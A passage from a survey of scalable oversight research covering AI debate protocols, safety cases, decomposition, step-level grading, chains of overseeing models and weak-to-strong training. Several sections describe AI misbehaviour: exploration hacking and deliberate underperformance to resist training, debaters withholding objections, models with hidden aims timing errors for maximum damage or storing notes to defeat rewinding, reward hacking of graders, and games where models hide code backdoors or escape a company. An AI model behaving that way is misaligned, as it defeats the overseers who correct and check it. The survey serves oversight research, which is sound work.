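The same three theorists and Brown-Cohen then published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates *ρ* for her argument. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. A person judges the last subclaim.

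In the example with 66 supporting papers, if the overall claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those at random. Over *d* levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would give a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Checking every subclaim at the bottom of the argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

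This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy regardless of what the other does, so Li and colleagues expect their game to be easier to train. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

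They also prove that any protocol that relies only on people's answers to its questions needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> questions to find a flaw with reasonable probability. Better rules can't reduce that number much without further assumptions about how people judge.

Bob's job in this protocol is so mechanical that debate may not need a second powerful model. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful. Computer scientists have long known how a weak checker can verify the work of a single untrusted computer, but their best-known methods require a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change. The checker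 can then test a random sample of the answers. Robustness is closely related to stability, so both lines of work need arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes oversight more efficient by using the developer's control over the model. The developer saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores that state and asks a different one. The model cannot adapt its answers to questions it doesn't remember. In a test that used an image classifier in place of human judgment, the checker consulted the classifier about 76 times, while the largest computation needed 67 million calls. But the checker only saved time on computations with more than about seven million calls, and the guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the developer does not rewind.

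### The safety case for debate

Even a perfect set of rules would not show that a model trained with them is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, sets out what else a developer would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI summarises this one as four claims:

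1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the models play it well enough.
3. The model behaves in much the same way after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The theorems about debate mostly concern the second claim. UK AISI wants them to provide *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity. It sees these as a middle way between experiments on current models, which may reveal too little about much stronger ones, and complete formal proofs about real neural networks, which may be out of reach. The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques".

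*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases more broadly because they are mostly written to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This suggests that the four claims, which the criticism does not undermine, need evidence that developers should start gathering before training.

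### Judges who make the same mistake every time

The proofs usually assume that people answer the final small questions correctly. If people are reliably wrong about certain topics, or certain phrasings reliably fool them, debaters can win by steering the argument towards questions with those topics or phrasings.

Irving suggests assuming instead that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on that fraction could overturn the answer. If they could, it would report uncertainty. One commenter on UK AISI's agenda doubted that this problem is small enough to formalise, since almost any human error looks systematic if you describe it in enough detail.

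Robust and stable arguments offer some protection, because they can still hold despite a few wrong answers of any kind. But this only works if errors are rare among the questions the argument uses, and in debate Alice chooses those questions. UK AISI therefore wants a version of prover-estimator debate in which Bob can block questions that exploit people's biases.

Lechner and colleagues show how much damage wrong verdicts can do when debaters have to learn from the verdicts how the judge will rule. Suppose the debaters would make at most *d* mistakes during training if every verdict were correct. If *k* verdicts are wrong, in some cases the number of mistakes rises in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus a smaller term. The cases were constructed for the proof, so real training may be less fragile, but a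 low error rate among judges does not guarantee a low error rate in the model.

### Models that hold back

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately never tries some behaviour, so training cannot reinforce it. In a debate, Bob might withhold his best objection, so that Alice never learns to avoid the error and the final model looks more honest than it is.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform in selected ways, and the models successfully resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they know enough about their training, and do so more often when they learn this indirectly from their surroundings. Because the resistant models were trained to resist, the study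 shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not that it happens in ordinary training.

UK AISI suggests testing whether debaters are holding back by freezing one and training the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that neither was holding back. However, a debater that kept holding back during the extra training would produce the same result. UK AISI also suggests sampling many answers from a weaker, trusted model to estimate how much a debater should gain by exploring. This check doesn't rely on the debater's cooperation, but it may miss abilities that the weaker model lacks.

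### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Even if honesty is provably the best strategy, training may not find it. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. Alice begins by guessing an answer and an argument, and keeps them as long as she wins. Bob tries to minimise his worst-case losses. Since the worst case is an Alice who cannot be beaten, every strategy is equally good by this standard, including one that lets her win with a wrong answer. In a quarter of cases, Alice starts with a wrong answer that Bob never challenges, so she repeats it forever.

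They fix this by judging Bob only on losses he could have avoided. Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training goes on. But in another example, debaters who compete under this rule can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues conclude that researchers should explore training with cooperating models. Their model leaves out the obvious risk that debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Still, the result weakens the assumption that competition is always the best way to learn from a judge.

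### When most answers are correct

Even if training succeeds, a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy still allows a thousand mistakes in a million answers. If they occur at random, most may be harmless, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose to make them when they would do the most damage.

Continuing to train the model during deployment can keep the average error rate low as conditions change, but it cannot rule out a single disastrous mistake. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether a similar method could screen actions before the model carries them out. It also asks whether models could decline to answer dangerous questions without removing the cases most needed for training.

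Correct answers can also be harmful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who follow the rules honestly may still disclose unwanted information in the transcript. Many tasks have several good answers, and a model with a hidden aim could always choose the one that serves that aim. UK AISI calls for ways to make models choose at random among equally good answers. However, a model could get around a simple version of this by rewording its preferred answer until it passed.

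### Problems a theorist could start on

Some of these gaps are already precise mathematical questions. UK AISI's list includes the following:

- Reduce the computing power that Bob needs in prover-estimator debate, or prove that the current bound is the best possible.
- Prove that constructing Bob takes exponential time, or find reasonable assumptions under which it doesn't.
- Weaken the requirement that Alice estimate probabilities accurately in order to choose the right subclaim.

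The list still uses the earlier definition of stability, so a theorist should begin with the corrected paper. The protocol from Li and colleagues also makes these questions less pressing, because its Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. Given their lower bound, a more valuable problem is to find a realistic assumption about human judgment that allows a more efficient protocol. Chen and colleagues show that such assumptions can help a great deal, since the checker needs to consult the source only once if the answers follow a certain kind of simple algebraic formula. Human judgment almost certainly doesn't follow such a formula, but a weaker kind of regularity might be enough.

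Lechner and colleagues give an exact formula for the number of mistakes that cooperating debaters must make. Finding one for competing debaters is another clear open problem.

Other problems need a good definition before anyone can prove much. Engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and UK AISI asks whether similar redundancy could make an unstable argument in ordinary language stable. It also wants a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that debate could return a model's best guess when nobody can be sure of the answer. One proposal is to call a model honest if no small calculation using its own abilities could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Preventing exploration hacking and preventing systematic human error also still need good definitions. They matter more to the safety case than a better bound on Bob's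 computing power, but they are less likely to yield a result within a year.

### Do these proofs apply to neural networks?

Every theorem here concerns debaters that nobody has built. Real debaters are neural networks, which may get stuck in poor strategies. Irving says that the accuracy of current models drops sharply after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas people can argue for hours.

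He answers that experiments have the opposite weakness. They use real networks, but none far beyond human ability, while a mathematical model can at least describe such networks. The work on obfuscated arguments supports his view. Barnes found these arguments with human debaters, and theorists turned them into a simple mathematical problem, which led to protocols that avoid them under stated conditions. Those conditions are useful because researchers can check them without waiting for superhuman models.

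The positive theorems give weaker evidence about real training than the negative ones, because training may fail to find the honest strategy even when it is the best one. If honesty isn't the best strategy even for ideal players, a developer needs a specific reason to expect better from a neural network. Negative results can also mislead, since they often depend on worst cases, such as factoring a 600-digit number, that real arguments may seldom resemble.

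Stability is the easiest condition to check. A team could collect models' arguments on legal, scientific and programming questions, ask experts which errors would overturn each conclusion, and estimate *ρ*. If *ρ* were typically 4, a three-level debate in the protocol from Li and colleagues would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. If it were 20, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 1 in 8,000, and debate would probably require too many resources to use as a training signal.

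## Breaking a hard judgment into easier ones

In decomposition, a person splits a judgment that is too hard to make in one go into easier parts, settles those parts with a model's help, and combines the results. Unlike debate, it has no opponent to pick out the part of an argument that the judge should check.

Suppose a 200-page report recommends that a city build a tram line rather than add buses, and a council member has an afternoon to decide whether to trust it. She can't check the whole report, but she can check whether a survey contains a figure that the report quotes from it. If she had reliable verdicts on the figures, she could use them to judge the claims that rest on them, then use the verdicts on the claims to judge the chapters, and those on the chapters to judge the report. If the report has ten chapters, each with ten claims that rest on five figures apiece, that makes 611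 small judgments. Few are hard, but there are far too many for her, so a model has to learn to make most of them.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train such a model without giving it any correct answers. Call the model *X* and the person *H*. Each round goes like this:

1. *H* receives a question and asks *X* a subquestion that would help to answer it.
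2. *H* reads the reply, asks further subquestions up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question.
3. *X* trains on pairs of questions and *H*'s final answers, so that it learns to give the same answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The improved *X* replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

A second model learns to imitate how *H* chooses subquestions and combines the replies. It then produces most of the training data, so *H* only has to work through a sample of the questions.

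In the tram example, *X* gives random replies at first, so the council member can only answer questions she can handle alone, such as whether a survey contains a certain figure. *X* learns to answer those. She can then judge a claim by asking *X* about the five figures behind it, and *X* learns to judge claims directly. It next learns to judge chapters, and then whole reports. At every stage, *X* learns something only slightly harder than what it can already do. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safeguard in which the person and the copies of the model also inspect the model as it trains.

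Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the task is to find where an item in a list of 64 ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. To find its place after 60 shuffles, *H* asks where it lands after 30, then where an item starting from that place lands after another 30. *X* learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

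In these experiments, though, *H* was a short program that always split the question correctly. The experiments show that the training loop can work, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't test whether people can split real questions. They also show a small loss of accuracy at each level, because *X* has to get several subquestions right to get one question right. If *X* is right about each figure 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all five figures behind a claim only 90% of the time.

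### Recursive reward modelling

Amplification trains a model to imitate answers that a person and some helpers can produce. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted to train models to do work that the person and the helpers can only grade. Their method, recursive reward modelling, builds up a series of models:

1. A person rates the first model's work on a task simple enough to grade unaided. The first model trains on these ratings through a reward model, as in RLHF.
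2. The first model helps the person rate a second model's work on a harder task. A new reward model learns from these assisted ratings, and the second model trains against it.
3. The second model helps the person rate a third, and so on.

The council member could use this method to train a model that writes transport reports. The first model would learn to compare figures with their sources. The second would learn to review chapters, and she would grade its reviews with the first model's help. The third would write reports, and she would grade them with the second model's help. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels, where the helpers do jobs easier than writing the novel, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop.

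The method depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct can already answer the question. Asking the model to explain its answer usually solves this problem, because an explanation is easier to check than to produce.

### Judgments that do not split cleanly

Some judgments don't seem to divide into easier ones. An editor may have to keep an entire novel in mind to tell whether its ending works, and separate reports on the plot, grammar and characters may not help much.

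Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of *X* working together do only 10% better than one copy, their answer is still a better training target than *X* could produce alone. The copies can also work one after another, so a task may still be suitable even if it is hard to divide among people working at the same time. The finished model need not follow the split either, since it may learn to judge the problem as a whole.

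This is a good answer to the worry about efficiency, but it assumes the person can tell which replies are improvements. An editor who receives ten plausible reports on a novel and weighs them badly may reach a worse verdict than before, and *X* would learn that verdict.

Combining the parts is a separate difficulty. Suppose the tram report's revenue chapter is based on 40,000 passengers a day, but the trams in its vehicle chapter can carry only 25,000. Every figure matches its source and each chapter is sound by itself, but the recommendation rests on a contradiction. The council member could have a model compare all 45 pairs of chapters, but comparing every pair of the 100 claims would take 4,950 comparisons, and checking every group of three would take 161,700. She must also avoid counting two claims as independent support when both rest on the same survey.

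Splitting an evaluation into parts can also leave something out. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody grades one aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction. They suggest having one model propose a split and another point out what is missing. This should work for omissions the critic can recognise, such as construction noise missing from a transport report, but it helps less with considerations that neither the person nor the models have thought of.

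A more recent approach fixes the rule for combining the parts in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers each score one aspect of an AI agent's proposed action, such as its safety or how much of the code it touches. The system then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

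Here *U* is the agent's own rating of the action, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the score from overseer *i*, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the action's scores and the default's. No overseer has to understand the whole action, and the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

The weight *λ* rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each harmless one. If the developer will accept harm in 5% of cases, one harmful action raises *λ* as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In tests on software repairs, weak overseers used this rule to restrain a stronger agent that was trying to do damage, and the rate of harm stayed close to the target.

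The drawback is that someone has to find out, after each action, whether it did harm. That is possible when the damage shows up quickly, but if the agent hides a security flaw that nobody notices for a year, *λ* falls when it should rise. The rule helps most where people can't predict the effects of an action but can recognise them afterwards.

### Grading each step

A solution to a mathematics problem already comes in steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem is to raise 0 to an enormous power. The solution correctly identifies the exponent as a positive integer, then applies the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and arrives at 1. The rule is true, but the solution has swapped the base and the exponent. Checking the final answer would show only that 1 is wrong.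 In process supervision, the judge grades every step and can locate the mistake.

The early evidence was mixed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on school-level problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for one trained on people's worked solutions. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% from the first model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% from the second. The last two percentages are rough, because raters often disagreed about whether a step was faulty.

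Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that grading steps worked clearly better than grading only final answers on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A model was trained on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The researchers then generated many solutions to each new problem and kept the one with the highest score. On recent science and mathematics exams, this picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

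The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models on identical data. They used their best step grader in place of human labellers, and the grader trained on step labels still did better. But they used the graders only to choose between finished solutions, so the experiments did not test whether a step grader stays reliable when a policy trains against it and has thousands of chances to exploit its weaknesses.

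This is one reason DeepSeek gave up on step graders for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, that their correctness was hard to judge, and that a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek still found such graders useful for ranking finished answers. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better.

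The cost of labels is a more tractable problem. Fan and colleagues trained a small model to write out its reasoning, grade each step and then judge whether the final answer was right, but rewarded it only for that final judgment. The idea is that the model has to find the faulty step to judge the answer correctly, so it learns to grade steps too. Training on 3,200 solutions without step labels raised its score for finding the first mistake in a solution from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 without special training.

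They also derived a condition for when this should work:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side measures how much the written reasoning *Z* reveals about which steps are correct (*Y*), beyond what the model learned from first reading the solution (*R*). On the right, *H*(*D* | *R*) is how uncertain the verdict *D* is after that first reading. The next term depends on the model's error rate *P<sub>e</sub>*. The last term is how uncertain the verdict would remain even if someone knew which steps were correct.

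Suppose the verdict is a coin flip after the first reading, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the finished model is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves up to 0.47 bits. In mathematics, correct steps nearly always give a correct answer, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits about the steps. If knowing the steps still left half a bit of uncertainty about the verdict, that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

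That is roughly what happens with AI agents on tasks such as web research and customer service, where the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent often fails because of something it did not do. For example, an agent that books a flight without checking the return date has taken no step that is wrong in itself. Even in mathematics, one weaker model got better at the verdict but worse at grading steps, so it had probably found a shortcut.

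Some developers are replacing learned graders with checks that a program can run. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) rewards agents for reaching verifiable milestones as they operate a phone. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each basic operation has declared input and output types, and a program checks every step against them. Code suits such checks because a programmer can test one function at a time. These checks are harder to fool than a learned grader, but they don't measure whether a function was worth writing.

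### Chains of supervising models

Recursive reward modelling also forms a chain, with each model helping to supervise the next. Many plans for overseeing very capable systems rely on a similar chain, in which people check a model slightly stronger than today's, that model checks a stronger one, and so on. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow from one model to the next.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify this. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win ten times out of eleven. For each game, they fitted lines showing how skill in each role changes with general ability, then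 used them to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
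| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, so it isn't a clear exception.

All four figures assume the best number of rounds, but Engels and colleagues calculated them from games between pairs of models and never ran a chain. The models they tested spanned only 274 Elo points, so a gap of 400 lies outside their data. The result for backdoor code partly reflects programming skill. Stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

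The method of calculation is more useful than the figures. In a single round, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where *E<sub>G</sub>* is the overseer's rating at the game and *E<sub>H</sub>* is the opponent's. A chain succeeds only if every round does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances in each round.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when the two are equally able. In one round, the final model is effectively 400 points ahead, and the overseer wins one time in eleven. Adding intermediate models makes each round easier but creates more chances to fail.

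| Rounds | Gap in each round | Success in each round | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four rounds are best here, and the chain still fails two times out of three. If the game gave the overseer no advantage, a single round would be best, with a 1% chance of success. Long chains need rounds that almost never fail. A chain of ten rounds succeeds 60% of the time if each round has a 95% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A developer would therefore gain more from a task that strongly favours the overseer than from adding models to the chain.

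Multiplying the chances of success assumes, perhaps wrongly, that rounds are independent and that one failure makes the whole chain fail. If an overseer missed a fault in one model, that model might approve a successor with the same fault, which would make later rounds less reliable than the formula suggests. But a later check might catch an earlier failure. If independent audits caught half of the failures in a ten-round chain with a 95% chance of success in each round, the chain's chance of success would rise from 60% to 78%.

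In audits of this kind, the auditor needs independent access to the evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack sees only what the previous judge passes on, later judges have no more information than the first. Even a hundred reviewers cannot discover that a survey was misquoted if they read only a summary of the tram report, because someone has to open the survey to find the error.

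Corrections can also hide a model's weaknesses. If an overseer fixes a model's mistakes before anyone measures its work, the model looks more capable than it is, and the developer may trust it to supervise the next one. In a simulation in *Minimal Oversight* (2026), this effect grew with each of five layers. The simulation is weak evidence about real systems because it shares the assumptions of the theory it tests. Still, it takes little effort for a developer to test each model without its overseer's corrections before promoting it.

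### What a team could test now

Researchers have yet to test splitting with people choosing the subquestions. A team could plant three kinds of error in long reports: misquoted figures, contradictions between chapters, and omissions of important considerations. Some participants would get a verdict from a model that had read the whole report. Others would ask the same model their own subquestions, with the same total computing power. Current models can read 200 pages at once, so the first group would set a demanding baseline. If splitting helped only with misquoted figures, the difficulty would lie in combining the answers to the subquestions.

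Chains can also be tested directly now. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for studies that track whether review and correction still work from one model to its successors. A team could take four open models of increasing size, train each on the verdicts of the one before, and keep the answer key hidden. It would then compare the largest model with a copy trained directly on the smallest model's verdicts to see whether the intermediate rounds helped. Repeating the experiment with a deliberate bias in the first judge, such as a preference for long answers, would show whether later rounds reduce or amplify that bias.

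## Training a strong model on weak labels or none

Critique, debate and decomposition are ways to improve the judge's verdicts. Developers can also train a strong model on the verdicts as they are, mistakes included, and rely on it to learn what the judge meant.

Suppose someone with limited Japanese labels 1,000 translations as good or bad and gets 150 wrong. A model that reads Japanese well could learn from these labels to recognise good translations, or it could learn to predict which translations this person would label as good. Both rules fit the 850 correct labels, but only the second also fits the 150 wrong ones. Training therefore favours the second rule, unless the person's mistakes are hard for the model to learn. Researchers use the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where a strong model ends up better than the supervisor who labelled its training data.

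### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to train, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of it on the correct answers to estimate its maximum performance. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

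The results, measured as the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closed, depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
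| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the ratings |

Predicting people's preferences is the job of a reward model, so the worst result came on the task closest to real post-training.

The confidence term rewards the student for trusting its own answer when it disagrees with the label. For each question, training minimises

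$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f,\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha \hat{f}\,\big)$$

Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is yes, *f<sub>w</sub>* is the supervisor's, and *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE (cross-entropy) is smallest when *f* equals the target after the comma. The weight *α* rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

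Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. At the start, the target is 0.7, so training pulls the student towards the supervisor. Once *α* reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so training barely changes the student's estimate. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, training this way raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

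The rounding relied on knowing the share of yes answers in advance. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. A developer looking for rare sabotage in a million lines of code would not know the right share.

The students also showed clear signs of imitating their supervisors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. On language tasks with large gaps, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap, or about 5 when training included the confidence term, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

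Some of the success may be due to easy tasks. On many of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A recovery score measured from the supervisor's level doesn't show this, so studies like this should also report the strong model's performance before fine-tuning.

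Burns and colleagues also used images to test whether the effect depends on models having read about similar questions during pretraining. AlexNet, an old image classifier, got 56.6% of a set of photographs right. Its student, a small classifier built on a network pretrained on images without labels, got 64.2% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining included no category names.

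### When the student should beat its teacher

Theorists have since worked out a simple case exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, build on earlier work to describe a student that can only learn certain patterns, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen model. The student picks up the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. In the cleanest version, measured in mean squared error,

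$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited error}$$

$$\text{student's gain over the supervisor} = \text{filtered error} - A$$

where *A* is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. Suppose the supervisor's error is 10, of which the student filters out 7, and *A* is 2. The student's error is then 2 + 3, or 5, half the supervisor's. If the student could represent all of the supervisor's mistakes, it would filter nothing and end up at 12.

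This is why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. A less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher if the student can't learn its mistakes.

The formula also points to a problem for human supervisors. Large models seem to have trouble imitating small models' mistakes, but they may inherit human errors more easily, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and are very good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues raised the same concern, and it is the main reason not to treat their results as a forecast.

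A developer also can't find out from unlabelled data whether the student has improved. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and trained students. In one, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels beats that supervisor by 3, and in the other it does worse by 1. Only the true labels differ, so a developer can use them to tell the situations apart, but no amount of unlabelled data is enough. In this simple setting, the number of true labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student.

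An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that a few true labels might also help a lot in practice. They fine-tuned a model on weak labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations with true labels. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same classifier on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Training on weak labels had made the right concept easier to extract from the model's activations, even though its own answers still contained the supervisor's mistakes.

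Theoretical results for more realistic students depend on what the student already knows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its supervisor if pretraining has put it close enough to a good solution, and that its improvement levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. When they tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of language models, the ability to beat the supervisor appeared fairly abruptly. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly assumes that the strong model already has the relevant concepts and that the weak model only has to draw them out. Both results therefore give little reason to expect weak supervision to work for a concept the strong model never learned.

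### Copying the change instead of the teacher

The newer methods try to separate what a weak teacher can usefully teach from its limitations. On-policy distillation, a popular training method, can cause problems here. The student writes its own answers, and training pulls each of its next-word predictions towards the teacher's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. After distillation, the student's score fell to about 50%.

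Feng and colleagues then used the teacher's improvement as the signal instead. They kept a copy of the small model from before its reinforcement learning and rewarded the student, for each word *v* it considered, by

$$r(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v)$$

where *π* is the probability that the small model gives the word. If reinforcement learning raised a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the small model gave a word 0.6 both before and after, the reward is 0, however strongly it favours that word. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. The same student rose to 63.1%, and a stronger one, with 4 billion parameters, went from 72.5% to 77.6%.

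The small model learned from an answer key, so the result shows a way to save computing power rather than to supervise work that nobody can grade. But a developer could use the method for oversight by training a small model on work that people can judge, then transferring the change to a model whose work they can't.

Under the usual form of reinforcement learning, the difference between the two copies of the small model is equivalent to the reward that produced it, up to a scale and a constant for each question. So if the small model had trained against a gullible judge, the student would also inherit the judge's blind spots. The signal also becomes unreliable when the student writes things that neither copy would have written. In one test, training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens scored lower (45.6%) than stopping at 2,000 (48.8%), possibly because the small models' signal is less reliable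 late in a long answer.

An alternative is to filter the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. Each student can then supervise the next, larger one, and the gains compound. Burns and colleagues tried a cruder filter, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and found that it stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate. The newer filter seems to use information that the supervisor's stated confidence lacks. It would be less useful against honest mistakes, because the supervisor's activations may not distinguish them from correct labels.

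### Training on a model's own agreement

If the strong model already has the concept, the weak labels might be unnecessary. In unsupervised elicitation, developers search for the set of labels that best agree with one another according to the model, then train the model on those labels. Consistency training is a broader term for methods that use agreement among a model's own answers as the training signal.

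Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced the best-known algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts from a pretrained model that has had no post-training and a pile of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "reply A is more helpful than reply B". It gives a set of labels *D* the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

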